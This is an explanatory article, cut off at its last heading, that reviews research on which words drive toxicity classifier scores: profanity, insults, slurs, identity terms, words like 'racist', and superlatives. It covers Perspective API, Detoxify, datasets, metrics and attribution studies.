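# Why toxicity classifiers weight profanity above slurs, words such as "racist" and superlatives, and what this does to content moderation

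## What toxicity classifiers are and the kinds of words they score

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely readers are to find it rude or abusive. News sites, forums and social networks use the scores to hide comments, sort them for human moderators, or warn people before they post.

A single word can change these scores a lot, and researchers disagree about which words have too much influence. Many studies find that swear words and plain insults raise scores, while hostility towards a group often scores low if the writer stays polite. Others find that classifiers give too much weight to words that merely name a group or discuss prejudice, such as "gay" or "racist". Both findings can be true of the same classifier, and some of the disagreement comes from grouping together words that affect scores differently.

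### How a classifier is made

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the process in unusual detail. The paper is about finding personal attacks on English Wikipedia, a narrower target than toxicity, but the steps are the same.

They began with 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks, too few to learn much from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, made around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, so the combined set contained far more abuse than Wikipedia does.

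At least ten paid crowd workers then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers labeled each comment in two ways, with the majority verdict and with the fraction of raters who called it an attack (0.7 for seven out of ten). Models trained on the fractions did better, even at predicting the majority verdict.

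For training, Wulczyn and colleagues cut the comments into words or into short strings of up to five characters. Strings worked better, probably because people spell swear words in so many ways. The simplest of their models, logistic regression, gives every string a number, adds up the numbers for the strings in a comment, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

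Here each x records the presence of a string, each w is that string's weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize cross-entropy across all the comments. For one comment, cross-entropy is −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where y is the label and s is the score, and it is smallest when the two are equal. A string that appears mainly in comments the raters disliked tends to get a positive weight, regardless of why they disliked them.

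In a model like this, each word has a fixed weight that one can look up. Most newer classifiers are neural networks that process each word together with its neighbours, so a word has no fixed weight. For these classifiers, "word weight" means how much the word's presence raises or lowers the score of a given text. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that Detoxify, the company's free classifier, gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7%. Without "stupid", the score was 0.05%.

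Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a platform acts on a comment, and the right threshold depends on the action. A site that deletes comments automatically has reason to set it high, while one that only sends them to a moderator can set it lower. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, the point at which the number of wrongly flagged comments equaled the number of missed attacks.

### Counting the errors

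Scaled to 100,000 ordinary Wikipedia comments, their results at that threshold look roughly like this:

| | Raters: attack | Raters: no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 567 | 333 (false positives) | 900 |
| **Not flagged** | 333 (false negatives) | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are real attacks, here 567 out of 900, or 0.63. Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, which is also 567 out of 900 because the threshold makes the number of false positives equal to the number of false negatives.

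F1 combines precision and recall into one figure: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is also 0.63 here. Suppose a stricter threshold flagged only 300 comments, 270 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 0.90 and recall would fall to 0.30, giving an F1 of 0.45, below their average of 0.60. Researchers prefer these measures to simple accuracy because abuse is rare. The classifier in the table labels 99.3% of comments correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would still get 99.1% right.

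All of these figures treat the raters' labels as correct, though raters also make mistakes. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) combined several classifiers, ran them on Wikipedia comments, and checked 200 false positives and 200 false negatives by hand. Some were clear mistakes by the combined classifier, which flagged "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." and passed "she looks like a horse". But the researchers thought that 53% of the false positives really were toxic and that 23% of the false negatives were not, so a good part of the measured error was in the labels.

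### The two public datasets

Much of the field builds on two collections of labelled comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw released the Wikipedia collection in December 2017 for a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. It contains 223,549 talk-page comments, and the catalogue for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow lists 159,571 of them for training and 63,978 for testing. Raters decided by majority vote whether each of six labels applied to a comment. Jigsaw defined toxicity in general but, as van Aken and colleagues point out, never published official definitions of the six labels.

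Civil Comments, a much larger dataset, is named after a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the plugin's makers closed it down, they put the public comments into an open archive, and Jigsaw paid to have them rated. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which has 1.8 million comments. Of these, 8% are toxic, and about 450,000 are also labelled with the identities they mention. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to TensorFlow, they could not see the comment that the writer was replying to. Each comment's label is the fraction of raters who found it toxic. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) uses the usual threshold for this dataset and counts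 a comment as toxic if its label is 0.5 or more.

The table below compares van Aken and colleagues' counts for the whole Wikipedia collection with counts for a smaller part of Civil Comments that developers use to check models. The Civil Comments counts come from *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024).

| Label | Wikipedia (223,549 comments) | Civil Comments, validation part (97,320 comments) |
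|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 (9.6%) | 7,671 (7.9%) |
| Obscene | 12,140 (5.4%) | 525 (0.5%) |
| Insult | 11,304 (5.1%) | 5,769 (5.9%) |
| Identity attack | 2,117 (0.9%) | 664 (0.7%) |
| Threat | 689 (0.3%) | 224 (0.2%) |

Comments can have several labels, so some are counted in more than one row. Identity attack was originally labeled "identity hate" in the Wikipedia collection, which also has 1,962 comments labeled "severe toxic".

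Obscenity is ten times as common in the Wikipedia comments as in the news comments in Civil Comments, so how a classifier scores swear words may depend on which collection it was trained on. Insults outnumber identity attacks in both, by about five to one on Wikipedia and nearly nine to one in Civil Comments. The training part of the Wikipedia collection has only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats (*DAPI*, 2025), so a model has few examples from which to learn to recognize either.

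### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score. Its public definition of toxicity, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, covers any comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation, although the instructions to raters did not quite match this definition. The definition covers hatred of a group only if readers find it rude or unreasonable.

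Perspective also gives separate scores for narrower categories, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for using the service from the programming language R, describes profanity as swear words and other obscene language, and identity attack as negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity. A platform that cares more about bigotry than about swearing can therefore use the identity attack score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that most research on Perspective uses only the general toxicity score.

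Publishers adopted Perspective because careful moderation is slow. According to Google's *New York Times*, the newspaper could open comments on only about 10% of its articles in 2016, and it turned to Perspective to help its moderators sort comments faster. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was processing 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later put the figure at almost two billion, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages, so the 500 million that Hartmann and colleagues treat as the peak seems to have been surpassed. The Jigsaw page also credits Perspective with letting the Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Developers of language models also used the scores to filter training text and grade their models' output.

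The meaning of a toxicity score is disputed. Perspective's guidance, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, is that a score of 0.8 means eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score matches neither the share of readers who would object nor the severity of the abuse. They note that Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real website. Researchers have nonetheless often used a fixed threshold such as 0.7, frequently without reporting it.

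Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement. Old results were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that researchers could cite, so a finding about Perspective from 2018 may not describe the model of 2023. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let people keep studying those scores but not test new sentences.

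### Six kinds of word

Much of the confusion over what these classifiers get wrong goes away once one asks which sort of word is at issue.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Swear words and obscenities, whatever the speaker's intent | "damn" |
| Insult | A demeaning word aimed at a person that names no protected group | "idiot" |
| Slur | A derogatory word for members of a group, defined for example by race, sex or sexuality | "the n-word" |
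| Identity term | A neutral word for a group | "Muslim" |
| Accusation word | A word that charges someone with prejudice, or describes prejudice | "racist" |
| Superlative | An extreme form of an adjective | "worst" |

The datasets label whole comments rather than single words, and their labels match these kinds of word poorly. Profanity matches best. Risch and Krestel note in *Toxic Comment Detection in Online Discussions* that one swear word is typically enough to classify a comment as profane, so a simple blacklist can detect it. Slurs have no label of their own, and a comment containing one might be labelled an identity attack, an insult, an obscenity or all three. Accusation words and superlatives have no label either, so a classifier can only learn a weight for "racist" or "worst" from the comments in which they occur.

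Some words also belong to more than one kind. "Stupidest" is a superlative, but a high score for it may come entirely from "stupid". "Worst" is a better test of whether the superlative form itself affects the score, and "best" would be an even better one.

Racist comments are easily confused with comments that contain the word "racist". A racist comment disparages people because of their race, and Risch and Krestel classify such comments as identity hate. People who write them usually have no reason to use the word "racist". One Civil Comments example of an identity attack says sarcastically that "illiterate Africans" are just what Canada needs. It contains an identity term but no swear word or slur. "That hiring policy is racist" contains the word "racist" but doesn't attack anyone's race.

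A classifier that gives "racist" a large positive weight therefore raises the scores of comments that complain about racism, deny it or report on it, rather than detecting racism itself. Some of these comments may still deserve a high score. Saying "you racist" to another commenter is rude and could well make that person leave, which is all that Perspective's definition requires. So a positive weight for the word does not by itself show a fault, and one has to check how the classifier scores the complaints and the news reports.

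## The case that profanity and insults dominate the score

The claim that swear words and plain insults dominate toxicity scores can mean two things. It can mean that these words have more weight, so a single "idiot" changes the score more than a single word of another kind. It can also mean that they account for most of what a classifier flags, which also depends on how often people write them. A slur could have a large weight and still account for few flags because few commenters use it. Most of the evidence concerns the first meaning.

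### Adding and removing words

The easiest check is to score a sentence, change a word or two, and score it again. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, tried this on Perspective. "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93, while "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25. Another positive post's score fell from 0.98 to 0.08, but Surge had removed a reclaimed slur as well as the swear word, so profanity may not explain the whole drop.

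Surge's labellers then collected 500 harmless posts containing profanity and 500 toxic ones. Perspective scored 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic posts above 0.9. A site that deleted everything over that threshold would have removed 435 toxic posts and 305 harmless ones, a precision of 0.59. Deleting posts at random would give 0.50. According to Surge, Jigsaw told its raters not to label positive uses of profanity as toxic, so the high scores on harmless posts were mistakes by Jigsaw's standard too.

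The gap between 61% and 87% does show that the rest of the post made some difference. Surge tested no posts without profanity, so its figures can't show whether politely worded abuse would have scored lower. Surge also had a commercial interest in its conclusion, since it blames bad labels for the problem and sells better ones. The test is also old, and Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective after it. But the complaint persisted into 2025, when *Something Just Like TRuST* listed over-reliance on swear words among the criticisms of Perspective.

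Detoxify's "stupid essay" pair is a cleaner comparison because only one word changes. In the logistic formula, the drop from 99.7% to 0.05% corresponds to a change of about 13 units in the total inside the exponent. A change of 5 units is enough to take a score from 0.08 to 0.92. The writer was insulting an essay, not a person. But one pair is weak evidence about the average comment, and Unitary also reports that "Women are not as smart as men" scored 91.41%, though it contains no profane or insulting word.

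The best source for averages is Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova's *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022). They trained BERT, Google's language model, on the Wikipedia comments and found the ten words that had the most influence on its predictions in toxic comments, which were swear words and insults. They inserted each word at a random place in 10,000 harmless comments and recorded how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose. Then they did the reverse, masking the words in toxic comments. For comparison, they repeated both steps with the ten words most strongly associated statistically with the toxic label, and with 13 identity terms.

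| Words tested | Average rise when inserted | Average fall when masked | Occurrences masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most influential words | 0.41 | 0.34 | 475 |
| Ten words most associated with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 | 279 |
| Thirteen identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 | 55 |

The strongest evidence is that one swear word or insult, inserted at random, raised the predicted probability of toxicity about seven times as much as an identity term did. Such words were also far more common in the toxic comments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ebert and colleagues chose the swear words and insults knowing that the model already relied on them. The average for identity terms also hides differences between them. The same model gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a probability of 0.85.

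Some of the model's mistakes show how crudely it can rely on profanity. It flagged "dogs pee more than they poo" and a comment that read "fine with me" followed by the stray letters "ck". When Ebert and colleagues looked up the most similar training comments, they found people splitting swear words with dots and smileys, which left "ck" as a fragment. The model had apparently learned to treat that fragment as a swear word.

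### Dividing the score among the words

Adding and removing words tests only the words a researcher thinks of. Attribution methods give every word in a text a share of the score. The two relevant here are Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Here the words are the players and the score is the winnings. Suppose a classifier gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

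| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Both words blanked out | 0.02 |
| "damn" | 0.70 |
| "good" | 0.01 |
| "damn good" | 0.40 |

Adding "damn" to the blank text raises the score by 0.68, and adding it to "good" raises the score by 0.39. The Shapley value of "damn" is the average of the two, 0.535. Adding "good" lowers the score by 0.01 when the text is blank and by 0.30 when it already contains "damn", so its value is −0.155. The two values sum to 0.38, the difference between the scores of "damn good" and the blank text. For longer texts, the method averages over every possible order of adding the words. A 20-word comment has more than a million subsets of words, so in practice programs score only a sample of them.

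Integrated Gradients requires access to the inside of the model. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers. The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, and moves the numbers in small steps towards their values for the real comment. At each step it measures the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if one nudged each number slightly. It then adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

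attribution = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

Here f is the score, x is one of the word's numbers, x′ is that number's value in the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real comment. A word's share is the sum over all its numbers. As with Shapley values, the words' shares add up to the comment's score minus the baseline's.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied both methods to RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, after training it on 20,000 Civil Comments. On 4,000 test comments, it produced 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. In their summary table, they trace the false positives to over-reliance on a single trigger word and describe the attribution in the false negatives as weak and spread out. If this pattern held generally, it would match what the profanity view predicts.

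Dhara and Sheth are more cautious in their text than in their table. They write that the Shapley values only "occasionally" pointed to a single trigger word in a false positive, and that the triggers included political vocabulary as well as swearing. They chose their examples by hand and did not count how many of the 118 fit the pattern, so they show how a single word can cause an error, but not that one usually does. The one false positive whose Shapley values they print is a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses", which contains no swear word.

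Their Integrated Gradients results spread the credit over many more words, which might mean that the model was using context but could also reflect a weakness of the method. Ebert and colleagues tested attribution methods on a model that judges film reviews, where a rating such as "3 / 10" often reveals the reviewer's verdict. Integrated Gradients did poorly at exposing this shortcut. A simpler gradient method led them to a group of reviews, 98% of which contained such a rating.

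Outsiders can calculate Shapley values for a commercial service because the calculation requires only the service's scores. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this for five services, including Perspective, and ranked the words that contributed most to false positives. On HateXplain, a collection of posts, Perspective's top five were "gay", "fucked", "loser", "coward" and "balls". On ToxiGen, another collection, they were "terrorist", the n-word, "queer", "black" and "are". Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the false positives by hand and attributed only 2% to 6% to profanity and 5% to 23% to slurs, depending on the service.

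Profanity does not appear to come first in that ranking. But both collections are about hostility towards groups, so slurs and identity terms had more chances to cause errors than they would in comments on an ordinary news article. The ranking does show that these services react strongly to slurs, sometimes too strongly.

### From words to kinds of abuse

One can also ask which kinds of abuse move the score, whatever words express them. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, proposed a way to measure how a small change in a concept, such as insult, moves a model's prediction. It takes two models that share the same numerical representation of a comment: f scores toxicity, and g scores the concept. One nudges the representation in the direction that raises the insult score fastest, and sees how far the toxicity score moves with it. The ratio of the two changes is the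 concept gradient:

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

The symbols ∇g and ∇f are lists of how strongly each number in the representation affects g and f. If the lists point in similar directions, making a comment more insulting also makes it more toxic, and the gradient is positive. A value of 0.09 means that a small rise in the insult output raises the toxicity output by about 0.09 times as much.

In *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (2025), Garg, Singh and colleagues applied the method to a RoBERTa model they had trained on 36,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They first tested how well their concept model recognized each kind of abuse, and reported F1 scores of 0.84 for obscene comments, 0.76 for insults and 0.61 for identity attacks.

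Those labels seem to have got mixed up. The detailed results headed "obscene" contain 4,929 positive comments out of 10,000, or 49%, which is the share of insults in the training comments and not of obscene ones. Matching the results to the labels by size gives an F1 of about 0.94 for insult, 0.84 for obscene and 0.75 for identity attack. Identity attacks come out as harder to recognize than the other two either way. But recognizing a kind of abuse is a different matter from how much it moves the toxicity score, and for that one needs the concept gradients:

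| Concept | Comments correctly flagged | Comments correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.0913 | −0.116 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.0545 | −0.109 |
| Obscene | 0.0457 | −0.143 |
| Identity attack | 0.0456 | −0.0663 |
| Threat | 0.0301 | −0.0922 |

In the right-hand column, a negative value means that more of the concept would push the comment away from its "non-toxic" verdict.

The left-hand column supports the claim about insults but not the one about profanity. In correctly flagged comments, insult has the most influence, twice as much as anything except sexually explicit content. Obscenity and identity attack are almost equal, at 0.0457 and 0.0456, whereas obscenity should be well ahead if the model relies mainly on swearing. The right-hand column supports the profanity claim better, because obscenity has the largest effect in harmless comments, more than double that of identity attack.

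The near-tie also depends on the method. Garg and colleagues repeated the measurement with concept activation vectors, an older technique that assumes each concept is one fixed direction inside the model. Obscenity then scored 0.0484 on correctly flagged comments, and identity attack scored 0.0242.

These figures may be unreliable. If the mix-up of labels extends to the gradients, the order of these figures could change. The concepts also overlap a great deal. Garg and colleagues use a comment about sending somebody to "a home for the stupid" as an example of both a highly obscene comment and an insult, though it contains no obscenity.

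### Errors with and without swear words

Before attribution methods were common in this field, researchers mostly read through a classifier's mistakes. van Aken and colleagues did this in 2018 with classifiers older than BERT, so their counts are dated. Of the 200 toxic Wikipedia comments they checked that the classifiers had missed, 50% contained no common swear word or hate word. Of the 200 false positives, 60% contained swear words. In a collection of tweets, 18% of 55 misses contained no such word and 77% of 58 false positives contained swear words, but the tweets had been collected by searching for hateful keywords, so swearing was bound to be common among them.

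The Wikipedia figures partly support the profanity view, but they also mean that half of the missed comments contained a swear word and got through anyway. And the 60% is too high as a measure of wrongly flagged swearing, because van Aken and colleagues judged 53% of the same comments toxic after all. The two shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the sample must belong to both groups. That means at least a fifth of the "harmless" comments with swear words were toxic in the researchers' own view.

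Neither figure includes the comparison one would most like to see, which is how often a classifier flags harmless comments with and without offensive words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) has those numbers for GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, on 30,000 harmless Civil Comments:

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
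| With an insult, slur or swear word | 1,381 | 674 | 49% |
| Without one | 28,619 | 1,589 | 5.6% |

An offensive word made a false positive almost nine times as likely, so offensive words dominated in the sense of having by far the larger effect per comment. They still explained only a minority of the errors, because most comments contain no offensive word, and 70% of the false positives had none.

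GPT-4o is not a dedicated toxicity classifier, and the split might look different for Perspective or Detoxify. Some triggers are words that nobody would think to put on a list. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless news comments that never used the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four times or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

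### "Racist", "sexist" and superlatives

Very few direct measurements exist for accusation words and superlatives. There seems to be no published test that inserts "racist", "sexist" or "worst" into harmless comments and compares their effect with a swear word's. The claim that classifiers weight profanity above these words is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from lists of influential words that don't include them.

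*Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) describes a logistic regression model trained on 13,240 tweets to recognize offensive language. The words with the heaviest offensive weights were mostly profanity and insults. Adding tweets from a hate speech collection to the training data filled much of the list with words hostile to women and immigrants. The ranking therefore depended on the training data rather than on anything about swear words as such.

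The closest thing to a test of a superlative comes from the same model, where "best" was among the words that counted most towards a tweet being harmless, both before and after the extra tweets were added. So the superlative form doesn't raise the score by itself, at least in that model. "Worst" combines the form with a negative meaning. It was one of the strongest signs of a bad review in Ebert and colleagues' model of film reviews, but a bad review is not a toxic comment, and they did not report the word's effect on toxicity.

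A second list shows what human raters object to. For a 2021 competition, raters marked the toxic parts of comments from Civil Comments that earlier raters had judged toxic. *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) lists the words marked most often. "Stupid" came first with 973 occurrences, followed by "idiot" with 557 and "idiots" with 353. The only swear word in the top ten was "crap", in last place with 121. At least in these news comments, raters marked insults much more often than profanity.

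Karimi and colleagues then tried to find the toxic parts automatically. A neural network reached an F1 of 0.65. A short program that marked only bleeped words and words on a list reached 0.63, and still reached 0.52 when they cut the list to ten words. This is good evidence for the insult half of the claim. Much of what raters call toxic is a handful of words, so a classifier that relies on those words is partly reproducing the raters' judgments.

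The ten-word list includes only words that occurred at least 40 times and that raters marked as toxic in at least 70% of their uses. "Idiot" qualified with 84% and "hypocrite" with 88%. "Racist", "sexist" and all superlatives, including "stupidest", did not qualify, because either they occurred fewer than 40 times or raters marked them as toxic in less than 70% of their uses. The second reason seems likelier for "racist", which is fairly common in comments on news articles. That would tend to make a classifier learn a smaller weight for it, though this is inferred from the raters' marks and not measured in any classifier.

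How well swear words and insults predict toxicity depends on the source. *MuTox* (2024) compares a list of toxic words with human judgements of recorded speech. Listeners had called more than 80% of the recordings toxic when the list matched a form of "fuck" or "shit". "Stupid" and "fool" were very poor predictors, perhaps because native speakers find them mild. Slurs were reliable signs of toxicity but accounted for little of it. A heavy weight on "stupid" might therefore suit a news site but not transcribed speech.

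The gap would be easy to fill. Detoxify is free to download, and one could put "racist", "sexist", "worst", "stupid" and "damn" into the same few hundred harmless sentences and compare the scores. According to Yue, Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026, so only those who already had access can run the test on it before it closes.

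## The case that identity words are scored too high, not too low

When Jigsaw opened Perspective to the public in February 2017, people typed in sentences to see how it would score them, and Quartz printed some of the results the next day. "You're no racist" scored 77% and "I think you're being racist" scored 70%, while "some races are inferior to others" scored 18%. Later that year, Fortune (2017) repeated a finding from the technology site Engadget that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%.

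None of these sentences contains a swear word, so their scores suggest that classifiers already give too much weight to words about groups and prejudice. If so, "profanity first" is at best a partial description of how classifiers weight words. The evidence on profanity alone might suggest that words about groups and prejudice need more weight. Jigsaw said at the time that the software was still at an early stage, so later versions may have reduced the problem.

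### Tracing the fault to the training comments

Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), also reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They looked for 51 identity terms in the training comments and found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

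About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so we can estimate how often a comment containing a particular word was toxic. For "gay", the estimate is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%. The last column below shows the same estimate for some of the other terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments containing it that were toxic (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
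| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

According to Google, Jigsaw missed this at first because it had checked the raters' labels for mistakes, and the labels were correct. Only a second audit, after users complained, showed that the training comments contained too few harmless uses of identity terms. Google says most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. That doesn't match the table, where only "gay" passes 50%, though Google may be describing a larger set of comments than the Wikipedia ones.

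To repair the model, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms to its training data. They chose passages of various lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model might otherwise have learned that only long texts containing "gay" are harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages added instead. They trained each version ten times.

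They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". For each identity term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the repair and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random passages. These totals presumably cover all ten training runs, since the gaps for 51 terms can't add up to more than 51 in a single run. If so, the repair shrank the average gap from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

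The harmless examples helped, and the control shows that the improvement didn't come from extra text alone. But more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained, which is one reason researchers developed other methods of reducing identity bias. The repair also didn't make the model's misses more uneven, though this part of the test was easy. The toxic templates used phrases like "gross and universally terrible", which a model could catch without being able to recognize politely worded hostility.

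### Testing the vocabulary of television news

Dixon and colleagues chose their identity terms in advance. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) later tested a much wider vocabulary, and it comes closest to a direct test of accusation words and superlatives. The study examined whether Perspective could measure how uncivil a news programme is. It took 2,671 words from transcripts of three American shows: PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity.

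They put each word into five short sentences, including "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?", and had Perspective score them. The sentences only mention the word, so none of them is rude, and a score of 0.5 or more is a mistake even for a swear word. Two of the researchers sorted the words into offensive and inoffensive without looking at the scores.

| Words | Number | Average score | Reached 0.5 in at least one sentence |
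|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 65 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Other | 2,606 | 0.11 | about 2% |

The 2% comes from counting the words on their published list of errors, which has 50 entries.

Hede and colleagues point out that Perspective can't simply be spotting offensive words, since nearly half of them stayed below 0.5 in all five sentences. That's true, but this is weaker evidence that Perspective is sensitive to context than it looks. The offensive words they tested included "mad" and "hoax", which might score low in any sentence. And 35% of the offensive words stayed below 0.5 but still had clearly raised averages, so 89% noticeably raised the score.

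The table also supports the profanity view, because offensive words had a much larger effect than the rest. The opposing view depends on which of the other words caused trouble:

| Kind of word | Reached 0.5 in at least one sentence | Raised the average but never reached 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women", "LGBT" | "Black", "white", "Christian", "Catholics" |
| Accusation words | "sexist", "homophobic" | "racism", "xenophobic", "Islamophobic" |
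| Superlatives | "dopest" | none |

"Gay" and "Muslim" still caused errors, although Jigsaw had modified Perspective specifically to prevent those errors. Accusation words evidently differ too, since "sexist", unlike "racism", could push a neutral sentence's score over 0.5.

The right-hand column is much weaker evidence than the middle one. A word qualified for the right-hand column if its average score was above about 0.11, while a typical common word averaged 0.09. The 325 qualifying words include "eggs" and "sleet". Hede and colleagues didn't publish each word's score, so "racism" might have averaged 0.12 or 0.40.

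The study also doesn't settle the question for the words people argue about most. Neither list includes "racist" or "worst", perhaps because the researchers didn't sample them or counted them as offensive, as they did "stupidest". "Dopest" is slang for "best", and its high score may come from "dope" rather than the superlative ending. At most, the study shows that a superlative used as praise can cause a false positive.

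### Sarcasm with low scores

Hede and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. Two people rated each of 219 segments of about 200 words for incivility on a scale from 1 to 10. In one MSNBC segment, the speaker ridiculed the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July and predicted that he would next claim to have invented baseball and rap music. People rated the segment 7.63, and Perspective scored it 0.10. Two other sarcastic segments, rated 7.50 and 7.75, scored 0.12 and 0.15. By contrast, a Fox segment that called people in the media "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" was rated 8.13 and scored 0.80.

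This was enough to put the shows in the wrong order. People found MSNBC less civil than PBS, with average ratings of 4.97 and 3.87, but Perspective scored PBS slightly higher, at 0.17 against 0.15. PBS segments contained many more of the words that wrongly raise scores. They also contained more offensive words, often because a guest was quoting somebody or describing something terrible. One guest, who taught at a school where there had been a shooting, called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea she had ever heard.

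The sarcastic segments fit the profanity view well, since they were rude without using rude words and got low scores. But they aren't evidence about bigotry, because they targeted a politician, not a protected group.

### How much of the problem remained

Later tests of Perspective still found errors, though smaller ones than in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* compared 198 phrases in three languages. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. Few sites would remove a comment for a score of 32%. But the size of the problem depended heavily on the language. A sentence in which a gay man introduces his own story scored 30% in English, 5% in French and 71% in German.

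*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 3,728 test sentences for hate speech classifiers. The paper used them to test Perspective's identity attack score, which ought to suit this task best. The score wrongly flagged 16% of neutral sentences like "I live with two [group]" and 46% of positive ones like "I love [group]", but only 2% of harmless sentences containing profanity. This doesn't contradict Surge AI's finding that harmless swearing gets high scores, because Surge was testing general toxicity.

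Perspective compared well with its competitors by 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services. Neutral sentences flagged only because of an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives in the sample they read, against 15% to 27% for the other four. "Identity terms" is also too broad a category, because the effect varied by term. Replacing the majority group's term with "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+" label. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white" did.

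Some of the apparent bias may come from the test sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, inserted the names of seven groups into identical sentences from Röttger and colleagues' collection and tested four language models on them. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had flagged 10.4% of all the collection's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were identical, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the collection includes for only some groups.

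This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that don't hold the sentence constant. But Wang and Song compared the groups only with one another. If naming any group raised the score by the same amount, their method would find no difference, so it can't rule out the kind of error that Dixon and colleagues described. Wang and Song also found a clear case of the opposite error, in which two of the models missed hostile statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.

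### Average weight and reliability

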